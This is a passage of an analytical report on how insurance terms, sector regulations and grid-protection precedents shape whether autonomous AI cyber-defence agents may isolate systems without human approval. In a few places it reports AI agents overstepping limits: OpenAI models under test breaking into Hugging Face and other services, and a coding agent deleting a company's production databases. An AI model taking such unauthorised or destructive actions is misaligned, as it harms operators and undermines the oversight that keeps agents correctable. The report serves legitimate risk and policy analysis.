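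Tokio Marine HCC's form excludes any loss that involves a blackout or a regional failure of the electricity supply, whatever else contributed to it. The clause was probably written for businesses that lose power, but read literally it also applies to the company that supplies the power. The form also excludes bodily injury and property damage. A standard cyber policy therefore protects a utility's offices far better than its grid, though the utility can negotiate special terms.

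The late lockout is easier to claim for because the attackers got in without permission and encrypted the billing servers, which counts as a security breach under all of these wordings.

### The generative AI exclusions of January 2026

The ventilator patient's claim would go to the general liability insurer. In the United States, many of these policies use wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions, and PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed their text in full:

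- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) "arising out of" generative AI.
- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for a company's products and completed work.

After the blackout, CG 40 47 could leave the electricity company without cover for the patient's claim. CG 40 48 would hardly matter, because nobody was defamed. If the AI vendor's insurer had added CG 35 08, a patient who sued the vendor would have to rely on the vendor's own money for compensation.

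All three forms share one definition. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, describes a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A defence agent built on a large language model easily fits this definition. An older detector that only scores alerts probably doesn't, though an insurer could argue that a score is a response. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* supports the narrower reading by distinguishing AI that processes data and makes decisions from AI that creates new content.

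The words "arising out of" are broad. The broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI was only one contributing factor. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes an even broader clause from an actual policy, which excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI.

This wording applies even when a human approves the action. If an analyst had approved the agent's recommendation to cut the link, the patient's injury would still have arisen partly from generative AI. Under the broader clause, even a claim over the late lockout might not be covered, because an AI agent raised the alert. The exclusions therefore give an operator a reason to avoid generative models but little reason to make them wait for human approval. A fixed playbook of hand-written rules falls outside the definition, although it acts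 just as fast and without supervision. An operator that wants to keep its cover could end up with cruder automation and no more human judgement.

The number of policies that contain the exclusions is unclear. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, cites a count by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage. By the end of July 2026, insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force. A filing lets an insurer use a form but doesn't show how many customers received it. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI and the law* that most large American insurers have adopted the ISO wording or something broader. But Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal the same month that he didn't know how many insurers were using them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions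 Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

Some exclusions in directors' cover go further. The insurer Berkley has an exclusion for D&O and E&O policies that, as quoted by Independent Agent, applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". According to Insurance Journal, it also applies to the company's own policies and procedures on AI. A board that had carefully decided what the agent could do alone might therefore have no cover for a lawsuit about that decision. Because the exclusion applies to anyone's use of AI, an insurer might also invoke it in a lawsuit over a slow response if the attackers had used AI.

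### AI wording in cyber policies

Cyber insurers have mostly done the opposite. Coalition's *AI Coverage* advertises no AI exclusions and lists AI-driven claims that the company's policies would pay, such as those for ransomware written by AI. Coalition (2024) announced an endorsement (an amendment to a policy) that counted AI-caused failures of computer security as security failures, and the company has since put similar wording in its basic policy. This wording helps when someone tricks a company's AI into leaking data, but it helps less with a wrongful cut, where the agent keeps security intact and breaks something else.

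Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's survey of the 2026 market, calls cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now. Executives quoted in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) similarly said that insurers were mostly clarifying existing wording. However, Jenny Soubra of Verisk described two areas where targeted exclusions were under discussion. One was a single AI model causing losses at many organisations at once. The other was an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. A wrongful containment would fit this second category closely.

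Cover for AI claims can also be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million cyber programme that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim.

Insurers also sell cover designed for AI. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, compares the main products, and few of them suit a containment mistake:

| Product | What it covers | Use after the wrongful cut |
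|---|---|---|
| Armilla's AI liability policy | Other people's losses from AI errors, with no breach needed | Possibly customers' claims |
| aiSure, from Munich Re | A model missing an agreed performance threshold | Only if the parties had agreed a threshold for false alarms |
| AXA XL's generative AI endorsement | Poisoned training data, usage rights, AI Act violations | None |
| AIG's CyberEdge Plus | Physical harm and interruption from a cyberattack | None, because there was no attack |
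| Vanguard AI, from Chaucer and Armilla | Losses with mixed causes, divided by rules agreed in advance | Possibly, depending on the agreed split |

Testudo, a specialist insurer, designed its product for companies that use other firms' generative AI. It covers injury and property damage caused by AI outputs, so it might replace some of the cover that CG 40 47 removes. None of these products clearly pays for the operator's own outage, which leaves the operator arguing over what "system failure" means in its cyber policy.

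### Why insurers are cautious

Insurers set prices largely from past claims, and AI agents have produced few. Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND told Claims Journal that AI developers themselves were still learning how these systems work and what controls are needed to contain them, which makes the risk hard to price. Insurers may become less cautious. Zhu points out that cyber insurance grew before insurers had much claims history, because they priced it from scenarios and estimates of exposure.

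The second difficulty is deciding whether an insured event has happened. In the July 2026 incident that prompted the Australian note on agentic AI, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then confirmed that its models had done it, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent, so the break-in had no attacker in the usual sense.

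*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains how insurance might treat such a case. The victim is in a fairly good position, because typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access regardless of who or what gains it. The company running the AI is in a worse position, because its cyber policy may pay only if its own systems failed, and its professional liability policy generally requires an alleged wrongful act. Insurers may also point to clauses that exclude deliberate harm. Stewarts argues that intent is a human state of mind, so a company shouldn't be treated as having intended what its software did.

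This was more a legal puzzle than an insurance claim, since Claims Journal found no reported damage. A wrongful containment would be an even harder case, because the electricity company would be both the agent's operator and its victim, and nobody would have gained unauthorised access. The closer precedent is the April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a software company whose AI coding agent deleted its production databases in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the agent used valid credentials, so there was no attacker and possibly nothing to trigger cover. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* says that a poor decision within the authority a company granted its agent may look like an ordinary operating loss. The law firm advises companies to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of any human approvals.

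The third difficulty is that one fault can affect many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, and more than 130 would be very rare. Now suppose all the clients run the same agent, and the only risk is a 1% chance a year of a faulty update that hits everyone. The average is still 100 claims a year, but there are none in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other, costing $10 billion. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

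The July incident was a small example of one source with several victims. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got into accounts at four services, and another company, Modal Labs, said its systems were among those affected. Whether an insurer treats such a series as one event or several determines how many deductibles the client pays and how much cover is available.

When many operators use the same agent, human approval is worth more to their insurer than to any one of them. If a faulty update leads the agent to propose cutting the OT link at fifty utilities, the fifty analysts probably won't all approve it. A single company deciding whether to wait for approval doesn't count that benefit.

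### How insurance rewards speed

Insurers also pay much of the cost when a company responds slowly to ransomware, so they want attacks contained quickly. On application forms for cyber cover, they now commonly ask whether the company runs endpoint detection (software that watches laptops and servers for signs of attack) and whether someone responds to its alerts at night.

Some insurers provide incident response themselves. CFC advertises more than 200 specialists available around the clock and includes attack prevention in its policy. Coalition charges its Canadian customers no deductible on incident response if they use its own team, which removes a barrier to "fast reporting and decisive action", according to Insurance Journal (2026). Beazley's breach response cover includes expert help to contain a data breach in progress. Tokio Marine HCC's voluntary shutdown clause also removes a barrier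 to action, because an executive who is unsure whether to disconnect a system knows that the insurer may pay for the lost income.

A company's statements in its insurance application can bind it. Under Tokio Marine HCC's form, they become part of the policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the customer had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to void it. A company that has told its insurer it contains attacks at any hour could therefore put its cover at risk if containment has to wait for a duty manager who is slow to answer the phone at night.

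An analyst who is awake and has authority to disable accounts would satisfy these questions, so none of this requires software to act without a person. Attackers' speed may make that answer less convincing, though. In *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, Snape reports that William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, argues that AI lets attacks do damage before detection and containment take effect.

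### Whether underwriters ask about autonomy

Insurers are starting to ask about AI agents when they decide whether to cover a company and on what terms. Snape reports that, according to CyberCube, insurers were watching how much access agents have, whether safeguards apply before high-impact actions, and whether the company can detect abnormal behaviour. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish supervised AI from fully autonomous systems. It suggests that they ask whether a named person is accountable for each system and whether the company has written down what its agents must never do.

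Much of this is advice about what underwriters should ask, so it is weaker evidence of what they do ask. The evidence on price is weaker still. Fenwick reports that some insurers charge more or ask more questions where AI is involved, but doesn't link the increase to how independently the AI acts. Zhu argues that autonomy should be a primary factor in pricing, along with permissions such as the power to change live systems or control physical processes, but gives no premium that an insurer has charged on that basis.

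The questions also cover AI agents in general, including ones that make payments or answer customers. The safeguard before high-impact actions could be human approval or a short list of permitted actions. An operator whose agent can only isolate office laptops, and whose analysts can reverse that with a click, has a good answer without human approval, but would struggle to give one for the OT link.

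### What insurance does to the break-even

In the earlier example of the administrator's account, where waiting cost $0.4 million and a wrongful lockout $2 million, the break-even was 0.80.

Suppose the company's cyber policy pays 80% of attack losses but excludes wrongful containment. Waiting for the reviewer during a real attack then costs the company only $0.08 million, while the reviewer still saves it $1.6 million for each false alert. The break-even probability that an attack is real rises to 1.6/(0.08 + 1.6), or about 0.95. The agent therefore needs odds of about 20 to 1 that the attack is real, up from 4 to 1, to justify acting without review.

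| What the insurer pays | Break-even for disabling the account |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| 80% of attack losses, nothing for mistakes | 0.95 |
| 80% of attack losses, half the cost of mistakes | 0.91 |
| 80% of attack losses, and 80% of mistakes that a person approved | 0.96 |
| 80% of both | 0.80 |

Insuring only the mistakes that a person approved barely changes the result, because a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes approves only the other 20%. The result comes mostly from the imbalance between attacks and mistakes.

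At 90% confidence, acting alone has an expected cost of $0.20 million, all of which the company pays. Waiting has an expected cost of $0.40 million, but the company pays only $0.11 million and the insurer pays the other $0.29 million. The company therefore waits, which doubles the total expected cost.

This arrangement also costs the insurer money. If the insurer covered 80% of mistakes as well, the company would let the agent act, and the insurer's expected bill would fall from $0.29 million to $0.16 million. In this example, covering mistakes is cheaper for the insurer when the agent's confidence is between about 83% and 95%. Above 95%, the company would let the agent act even without that cover, and the insurer would pay nothing. The insurer may still refuse to cover mistakes, because it can't easily check that an agent reporting 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. Zhu also warns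 of moral hazard, meaning that companies may take less care once they have cover. An insured operator might, for example, spend less on reducing false alarms.

Real policies cover losses above a deductible and up to a limit, rather than a flat 80%, and the company pays the rest. Once an attack has used up the deductible, the insurer pays for every further minute of delay, so the company has almost no financial reason to hurry. If the attack will exceed the limit anyway, the company pays for all of the delay and its break-even returns to 0.80. A claim may also raise the next year's premium, which returns some of the cost of delay to the company.

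Insurance matters much less for the other two actions. For the laptop, the same 80% cover raises the break-even from 0.001 to 0.005, which makes no practical difference. For the OT link, it would raise the break-even from 0.98 to 0.995. But if the policy excludes all blackouts, the company bears the full cost whether an attacker or its own agent caused the blackout, so cover for office systems is a poor reason to wait.

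## Which sectors are most constrained

The same containment agent could protect a water company, a bank or a hospital, but a mistake would do different damage in each, and different regulators would ask about it afterwards. A sector is constrained to the extent that its operators have a legal duty, or a good reason, to have a person approve containment first. Five tests help to compare sectors:

1. Physical harm: could a wrong action injure people or damage equipment?
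2. Reversal: how long does it take to undo the action, and what stays lost afterwards?
3. Change rules: must someone certify, approve or formally test changes to the systems involved?
4. Lost service: does the operator face penalties when service stops?
5. Named decision-maker: do supervisors expect an identifiable person to answer for the decision?

Whether an action can cause physical harm and whether it can be reversed depend on the equipment, and an operator can do little about either during an attack. The operator can largely deal with change rules, penalties and demands for a named person beforehand, by testing the agent, recording who authorised it and planning how to keep service running. Those rules therefore delay buying and configuring an agent more than they delay any single action.

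The table first rates the systems that deliver each sector's service, then office IT. "High" means a strong reason to wait for a person. The ratings are judgements based on the rules and incidents described below.

| Systems | Physical harm | Difficulty of reversal | Change rules | Penalties for lost service | Named decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant controls | High | Medium | High | Low | High |
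| Hospital clinical systems | High | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Grid control rooms and substations | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Telecoms core networks | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rail signalling | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Pipeline controls | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Water treatment and pumping | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Bank payment systems | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
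| Office IT in any of these | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. In the United States, they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC (2026) describes NERC's cyber security standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), as results-based and notes that they specify no technology or method. The CIP standards contain no general requirement that a person approve containment. For example, CIP-007 requires operators either to limit failed login attempts or to raise an alert after a set number, so a control system may contain a threat by locking an account without human approval.

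The CIP standards constrain an agent mainly through the duties they place on the operator that owns it. A computer falls within their scope if its misuse or malfunction would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes. An agent that can cut the OT link might meet that definition if the control room depends on the link, as in the example of the wrongful cut. Software that only monitors or controls access to the more important control systems comes under many of the same rules. The operator must authorise the agent's access, log its activity and manage changes to it. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) warns that these duties may be hard to meet when vendors update models often or models run with little human oversight.

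The change rules can also be too loose. CIP-010 requires operators to keep a baseline, a record of each system's operating system, software versions, open network ports and security patches. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber points out in *AI Change Management for Utilities* that a vendor can update the model behind an AI tool without altering any of these. The agent may then start treating alerts differently without triggering the utility's change process, so a company could follow the standard and still run an agent that nobody had tested in its current form.

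In 2026 audits, FERC staff found AI tools inside utilities' CIP networks. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, operators generally controlled these tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access to grid systems and sensitive information. The auditors also found affiliates and outside companies controlling several operators' generation from a single point. Each operator had rated itself low-impact, although the shared control point met the medium-impact criteria. By the same reasoning, a vendor's defence agent that can act at many small sites might deserve a higher rating than any of those sites.

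Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* reports NERC's finding that grid operations increasingly depend on low-impact systems. In March, FERC (2026) approved a standard that covers detecting malicious communications at these small sites. An operator can meet the detection requirement with software that only raises alerts, without containing the threat.

CIP-003 requires each operator to name a senior manager responsible for its CIP programme, but that manager doesn't have to approve individual actions. FERC's first guidance on AI in energy trading, published in November, takes a similar approach. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) explains that the commission will hold a company responsible for manipulative trades even if its AI directed them. FERC is unlikely to be more lenient with an operator whose agent blacks out a town.

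Penalties for breaking a reliability standard can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day. A wrongful disconnection isn't automatically a violation, but investigators would look for one after the resulting outage. According to Mondaq, it is unsettled whether an AI's decision creates the same exposure as a person's. As of August 2026, no state regulator had addressed AI in utility operations, and an inquiry in Arizona concerned forecasting, procurement and planning.

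The standards are becoming more flexible. In March, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified CIP standards that accommodate systems running as software on shared hardware. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that NERC is considering a larger shift, from rules modelled on the OT of two decades ago to rules that set objectives. Such rules would make it easier to fit an agent into a compliance programme, though the operator would still have to show that the agent met the objective.

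### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants come closest to a legal requirement for prior human approval. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's operating rules, nobody may operate equipment that could affect a reactor's power level without the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. The rule was written for people, but it would be hard to reconcile with an autonomous agent disconnecting a pump's controller without that consent.

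The commission's cyber security rule requires plants to protect the digital systems behind safety, security and emergency preparedness, and to be able to detect attacks, respond and recover. Plants commonly send data from the reactor side to the office side through devices that carry traffic in only one direction. An intruder in the office network can't get back through these devices to the reactor side, so there is no inbound link for a defensive agent to cut during an attack.

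The commission's design criteria require protection systems that start emergency shutdown automatically and fail into a safe state. A reactor may therefore have to shut down without human approval, while a much smaller adjustment needs a licensed operator's consent. Shutdown is treated differently because engineers have analysed it in advance and know that it leads to a safe condition.

The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint advice on AI in 2024 that considers both how important an AI system is to safety and how autonomous it is. The detailed American rules may change, because a presidential order of May 2025 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise them by November 2026.

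### Pipelines and the Colonial shutdown

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates the cyber security of major pipelines through directives first issued after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. Operators must separate IT from OT so that each can keep running if attackers compromise the other, and must be able to isolate control systems when an incident in the office network threatens them. The directives list software for orchestrated and automated response, which runs playbooks, as an example of a suitable capability. They don't specify whether a person or a program decides to use it.

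Colonial's pipeline supplies nearly half the fuel consumed on the American East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a system in the office network and told the control centre's operations supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down. The company's chief executive told Congress that staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles had stopped (Blount, 2021). Colonial began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, after shortages and panic buying.

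The attackers encrypted Colonial Pipeline's office systems, and the company's own staff shut down the pipeline. Joseph Blount, its chief executive, explained that the company didn't know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, so shutting everything down was the surest way to contain it. CNN reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that the company was also worried about billing customers while its billing system was down. If so, fear of malware in the control system was only part of the reason for the shutdown.

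The decision to shut down may still have been right given what staff knew. Suppose an accident caused by malware in the control system would cost ten times as much as a five-day stoppage. Shutting down is then worthwhile if the chance of such an accident exceeds 10%, which staff who can't see into the OT network can't easily rule out. A tested way to separate the IT and OT networks would have given Colonial a less drastic option, and better monitoring might have shown that separation was enough.

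The Colonial shutdown casts doubt on the assumption that a human decision-maker is a restraint. Blount said that everyone at the company, from himself to field operators, could stop work if they thought the safety of its systems was at risk. The company had in effect authorised the most drastic containment in advance, and the supervisor used that authority on very limited evidence. An agent with the same evidence and instructions might have done the same thing sooner.

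But the supervisor used this authority once, after a colleague had found a real ransom note. An agent would have to judge every odd login and maintenance session. Even if it were as careful as the supervisor in each case, it would have far more opportunities to stop the pipeline unnecessarily. The Colonial shutdown therefore casts doubt on the idea that people choose small actions, but it does little to justify giving software the same authority.

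In May 2022 the pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million against Colonial Pipeline, alleging that its failure to plan communications for manual operation had worsened the supply problems. The proposed penalty was more for poor preparation for a stoppage than for the decision to stop. Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* questions whether it is safer to push operators to run pipelines manually when they would rather assess the situation first. A company worried about a similar penalty might hesitate before its next shutdown, whether a person or an autonomous agent proposed it.

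### Water, rail and telecoms

American water utilities face few cyber security rules. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess risks, including risks to their electronic and automated systems, and prepare an emergency response plan. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cyber security to the states' regular inspections but withdrew the policy after several states challenged it in court.

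Water companies can absorb some mistakes more easily because storage tanks give staff time to respond and staff can often run pumps by hand, as they did in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, when hackers took over a controller in November 2023. Isolating the controls for chemical dosing at the wrong moment would be more dangerous. The main obstacle for a small utility is probably staffing, since someone has to notice an agent's mistake and know how to run the plant without the isolated equipment.

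Railways have an advantage over hospitals and grids because stopping a train is usually safe, and signalling engineers have long designed equipment to stop trains when it fails. TSA's rail directives contain much the same requirements as its pipeline directives. Rules on changes are a tighter constraint. In the EU, an independent assessor must examine how a railway has managed the risks of a significant change, which makes it difficult to add an agent to signalling computers and harder still to let a vendor update the agent every month.

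Attackers can also exploit automatic stops. In August 2023, somebody halted about 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting the radio tones that trigger an emergency stop. The radio system could not check who was sending them. Nobody was hurt, but attackers could trick a containment agent in the same way, which would be more serious if the agent isolated a hospital server.

The worst mistake a telecoms operator can make is to block emergency calls. In September 2025 a failed firewall upgrade at the Australian operator Optus prevented hundreds of emergency calls from connecting, and the authorities linked the outage to deaths. An agent that can rewrite firewall rules in a core network could also block these calls. An engineer might correct the rule in minutes, but only after somebody noticed that calls were failing. Fines give operators another reason to be cautious. The British regulator Ofcom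 fined BT £17.5 million in 2024 over a failure of its emergency call service.

### Banks

European banking law is the most explicit in accepting automatic containment. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lists automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyberattack among the techniques a financial firm may use. It also requires firms to design network connections that can be "instantaneously severed or segmented". Banks therefore can't easily cite DORA as the reason they wait for human approval.

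DORA makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk and requires firms to test and approve changes to their systems. British regulators go further and hold named senior managers personally accountable. The regulators fined the bank TSB £48.65 million after a 2018 IT migration locked customers out of their accounts, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620.

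Central banks apply similar expectations to AI. The Bank of England's 2023 model risk principles, which also cover AI models, expect a bank to make a senior manager responsible for its whole framework for managing model risk. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed that financial firms assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. A bank can meet both expectations before an attack, and the senior manager can approve a list of permitted actions months before the agent uses it.

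The main risk for a bank is isolating the wrong system. If an agent disconnects a payment system on payday, no one suffers direct physical harm, but staff may spend days sorting out missed payments after reconnecting it. Fines for lost service give the bank a reason to wait before isolating a system, but also a reason to act quickly, since ransomware can close a bank for much longer than a mistaken isolation would.

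### Hospitals

A hospital's agent can isolate a server in seconds and a technician can reconnect it almost as quickly, but in the meantime a ward may lose its patient monitoring, drug charts or test results. Reconnecting the server does not make up for treatment that patients missed. The table therefore rates reversal as harder in hospitals than on the grid, where most customers suffer no lasting harm from a short outage.

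Rules on medical devices also constrain hospitals, because manufacturers obtain the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) permission to sell a device and decide what software it runs. A hospital that installs its own agent on an infusion pump may lose the manufacturer's support, so it usually has to rely on defences in the surrounding network. However, the FDA typically doesn't need to review changes that a manufacturer makes solely to strengthen cyber security.

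The security rule of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires hospitals and other covered organisations to have a procedure for reaching necessary patient records in an emergency. A hospital can therefore let software lock a doctor's account only if there is another quick way to reach those records, such as an emergency login that records who used it.

Cutting off a supplier can also spread disruption well beyond one hospital. In February 2024 ransomware hit Change Healthcare, which processed a large share of American medical claims, and its parent company, the insurer UnitedHealth, disconnected it. UnitedHealth said this kept the attack out of its other systems. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country struggled to process claims, some for weeks. The disconnection caused only part of this disruption, because the attack had already disabled much of Change. People decided to disconnect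 Change, so rules on approving AI actions would not have prevented the disconnection.

### Why power grids let relays act alone

Electricity grid operators, who run the most closely regulated physical network, have let machines disconnect equipment without human approval for more than a century. A protective relay measures quantities such as current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when they indicate a fault, such as a tree touching a line. This usually takes around a tenth of a second. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, also counts the relays' sensors, batteries, communications and control circuits as part of the protection system, so owners must maintain those too.

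A remedial action scheme covers a wider area. It detects conditions that engineers have specified in advance and responds automatically, for instance by disconnecting a generator or some customers to keep the rest of the grid stable. A containment agent does something similar when it cuts off one part of a network to protect the rest.

Grid operators accept these devices partly because their logic is fixed. Engineers can write down the conditions under which a relay will trip and check that it does. NERC (2016) explained in a petition to FERC that protection systems must operate in the intended sequence, so that the breaker nearest the fault opens before those further away. The petition also proposed requiring training on these systems for the relevant staff. Staff therefore know in advance what a relay is supposed to do, even though they do not approve each trip.

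Engineers must also study what happens when a scheme fails to act or acts by mistake. Under NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, *PRC-012-2* (2023), the grid must still meet its performance requirements if one component fails when the scheme is supposed to act. If one faulty component makes the scheme act when it shouldn't, the grid must stay stable and avoid cascading outages. The standard relaxes these tests for "limited impact" schemes, which can't cause or contribute to a cascade or similar collapse whether they act by mistake or fail to act.

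An outside organisation, the reliability coordinator that oversees the grid across a region, reviews each scheme before it enters service or before its function changes. Planners re-evaluate it at least every five years. NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2015), an early draft, explains that new lines or operating conditions can alter a scheme's effect even when its logic hasn't changed. Owners must also test that the scheme works, normally every six years.

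MRO's *PRC-004-5 Standard Application Guide*, from the reliability body for part of the central United States and Canada, explains that owners must also determine afterwards whether a protection system operated as designed or misoperated, and develop a plan to correct any problem. Automatic reclosing limits the harm from many mistakes, because breakers on overhead lines often reconnect the line after a short pause to test whether the fault has cleared.

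Relays still make mistakes. According to NERC's annual reliability reports, about 7% of protection operations were wrong in the years around 2020. Fixed logic can also do damage while working as designed. During the blackout of August 2003, a relay in Ohio treated an overloaded line as a distant fault and disconnected it, which helped to set off the cascade that left about 50 million people without power. NERC then wrote a standard to stop relays from disconnecting lines because of heavy load. Engineers know many of the failure modes because they have already occurred on the grid.

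It also took the industry years to agree on enforceable rules. In *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, Henneberg and Erwin, engineers at two utilities, recall that in 2007 FERC found several of the original standards unenforceable, objecting that they were "fill in the blank". FERC approved the replacement in September 2017 (*Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard*, FERC, 2017), and most of its requirements took effect in 2021. Regulators who start now on similar standards for learning systems have a precedent, but it took more than a decade to put in place.

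### Whether a learning system could pass the same tests

A learned model could pass the test for wrongful operation if its list of actions is short. Engineers can study the effect of a mistaken disconnection without understanding why the software chose it. An agent with 20 possible actions can combine them in more than a million ways, even ignoring order. If simple software outside the model blocks the agent after two actions until a person steps in, engineers need to study only 210 cases, made up of 20 single actions and 190 pairs.

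Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report on that kind of barrier, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. In their interpretation, more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. An agent with such a barrier could probably meet the equivalent of the grid's "limited impact" test for office machines and many individual substation devices.

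Showing that the agent will seldom make a mistake is much harder. If it judges 1,000 sessions a day that cross the OT link, and the company will accept one wrongful cut in ten years, the acceptable error rate is one in 3.65 million judgements. When a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The company would therefore need about 11 million tests without a wrongful cut. At an assumed two cents each, the tests would cost $220,000, and the company would have to pay that again whenever the vendor changed the model.

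Current research systems are far from that level. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* reports that C2E2, a project at Sandia National Laboratories, reached 95% accuracy in detecting and locating threats to energy systems. If the other 5% were errors spread evenly over the 1,000 daily sessions, the system would make 50 mistakes a day. That accuracy is useful for directing an analyst's attention but does not justify disconnecting a control room. Sandia is also working on STAISYS, which tests AI in simulations of energy infrastructure, and simulation is the only plausible way to reach millions of tests.

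Even millions of tests would not establish a defence agent's reliability as fully as they would a relay's. A relay responds to physical events such as lightning, which don't adapt to its settings. An attacker can look for the one input that the agent's tests missed and use it repeatedly, so an error rate from random trials may be a poor guide to performance under attack.

Shared models, which already worry insurers, also complicate assessments under PRC-012-2. The standard covers the failure of a single component, which makes sense when two relays rarely fail at the same moment for the same reason. If one model guards 50 substations, engineers would have to treat it as a single component and study what happens if it acts wrongly at all of them. A regional limit on simultaneous disconnections would help, provided it ran on separate software.

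Model updates are the easiest of these obstacles to deal with. An operator can freeze the model until it has tested each update, as it would with changes to a relay's settings. The FDA is already more flexible with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. An electricity regulator could allow the same for containment agents.

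Speed is also a weaker argument for automating cyber defence than for automating protective relays. Nobody can approve a relay's action, because the fault would destroy equipment before the operator had read the message. Attackers usually need minutes, which often gives someone on shift with the authority to cut the OT link enough time to do so. Operators can therefore speed up the human decision, which relay engineers could not do. Yazdinejad and colleagues also warn that isolating a substation may unintentionally disrupt neighbouring systems without clear attribution.

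### A ranking

Nuclear plants are the most constrained. Their rules come close to requiring an operator's consent for actions that affect the reactor, changes need thorough review, and mistakes could have severe consequences. The plants also have less need for a containment agent at the boundary, because one-way connections already provide much of that containment.

Hospital clinical systems are the second most constrained, although fewer rules apply to them than to nuclear plants or the grid. Wrongly isolating a system can hurt a patient within minutes, and a technician can't reverse the injury. Grid control rooms and substations are third. They have strict change rules, and mistakes there can do great harm, but their engineers have decades of experience in deciding which automatic disconnections are safe.

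Telecoms core networks rank fourth because they carry emergency calls. Rail signalling and pipelines follow, but their order is debatable because railways have stricter rules on changes, while a stopped pipeline takes longer to restart. Water systems are less constrained because they have few restrictive rules and some physical slack.

Banks are the least constrained sector in this ranking, despite heavy supervision. Supervisors want evidence that somebody responsible decided how the agent may act, and a bank can supply that evidence long before an attack. DORA expressly contemplates automated isolation, and a mistaken isolation rarely injures anyone. Giving all five tests equal weight would put banks near the middle, because penalties and named managers count heavily against them.

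The limits on autonomous defence often vary less between sectors than between two networks in the same company. Isolating a billing clerk's laptop costs about as much at a nuclear plant as at a water company, if the office and control networks are properly separate. In the invented electricity company, the confidence needed to act without human approval ranged from about 0.1% for the laptop to 98% for the OT link. The joint OT principles make a similar division, calling for a human in the loop only for AI that controls physical processes.

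The labels IT and OT don't always show where an autonomous response could disrupt a service. A bank's payment system is IT, but it is also the service the bank provides. A computer at a nurses' station may be the same model as one in the hospital's billing office, with the same operating system and security software. If the nurses' computer displays the ward's drug charts, an agent that isolates it on slight suspicion could delay a patient's medicine, so the hospital has to tell the agent which machine is which.

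## What the evidence shows about the effect on deployment

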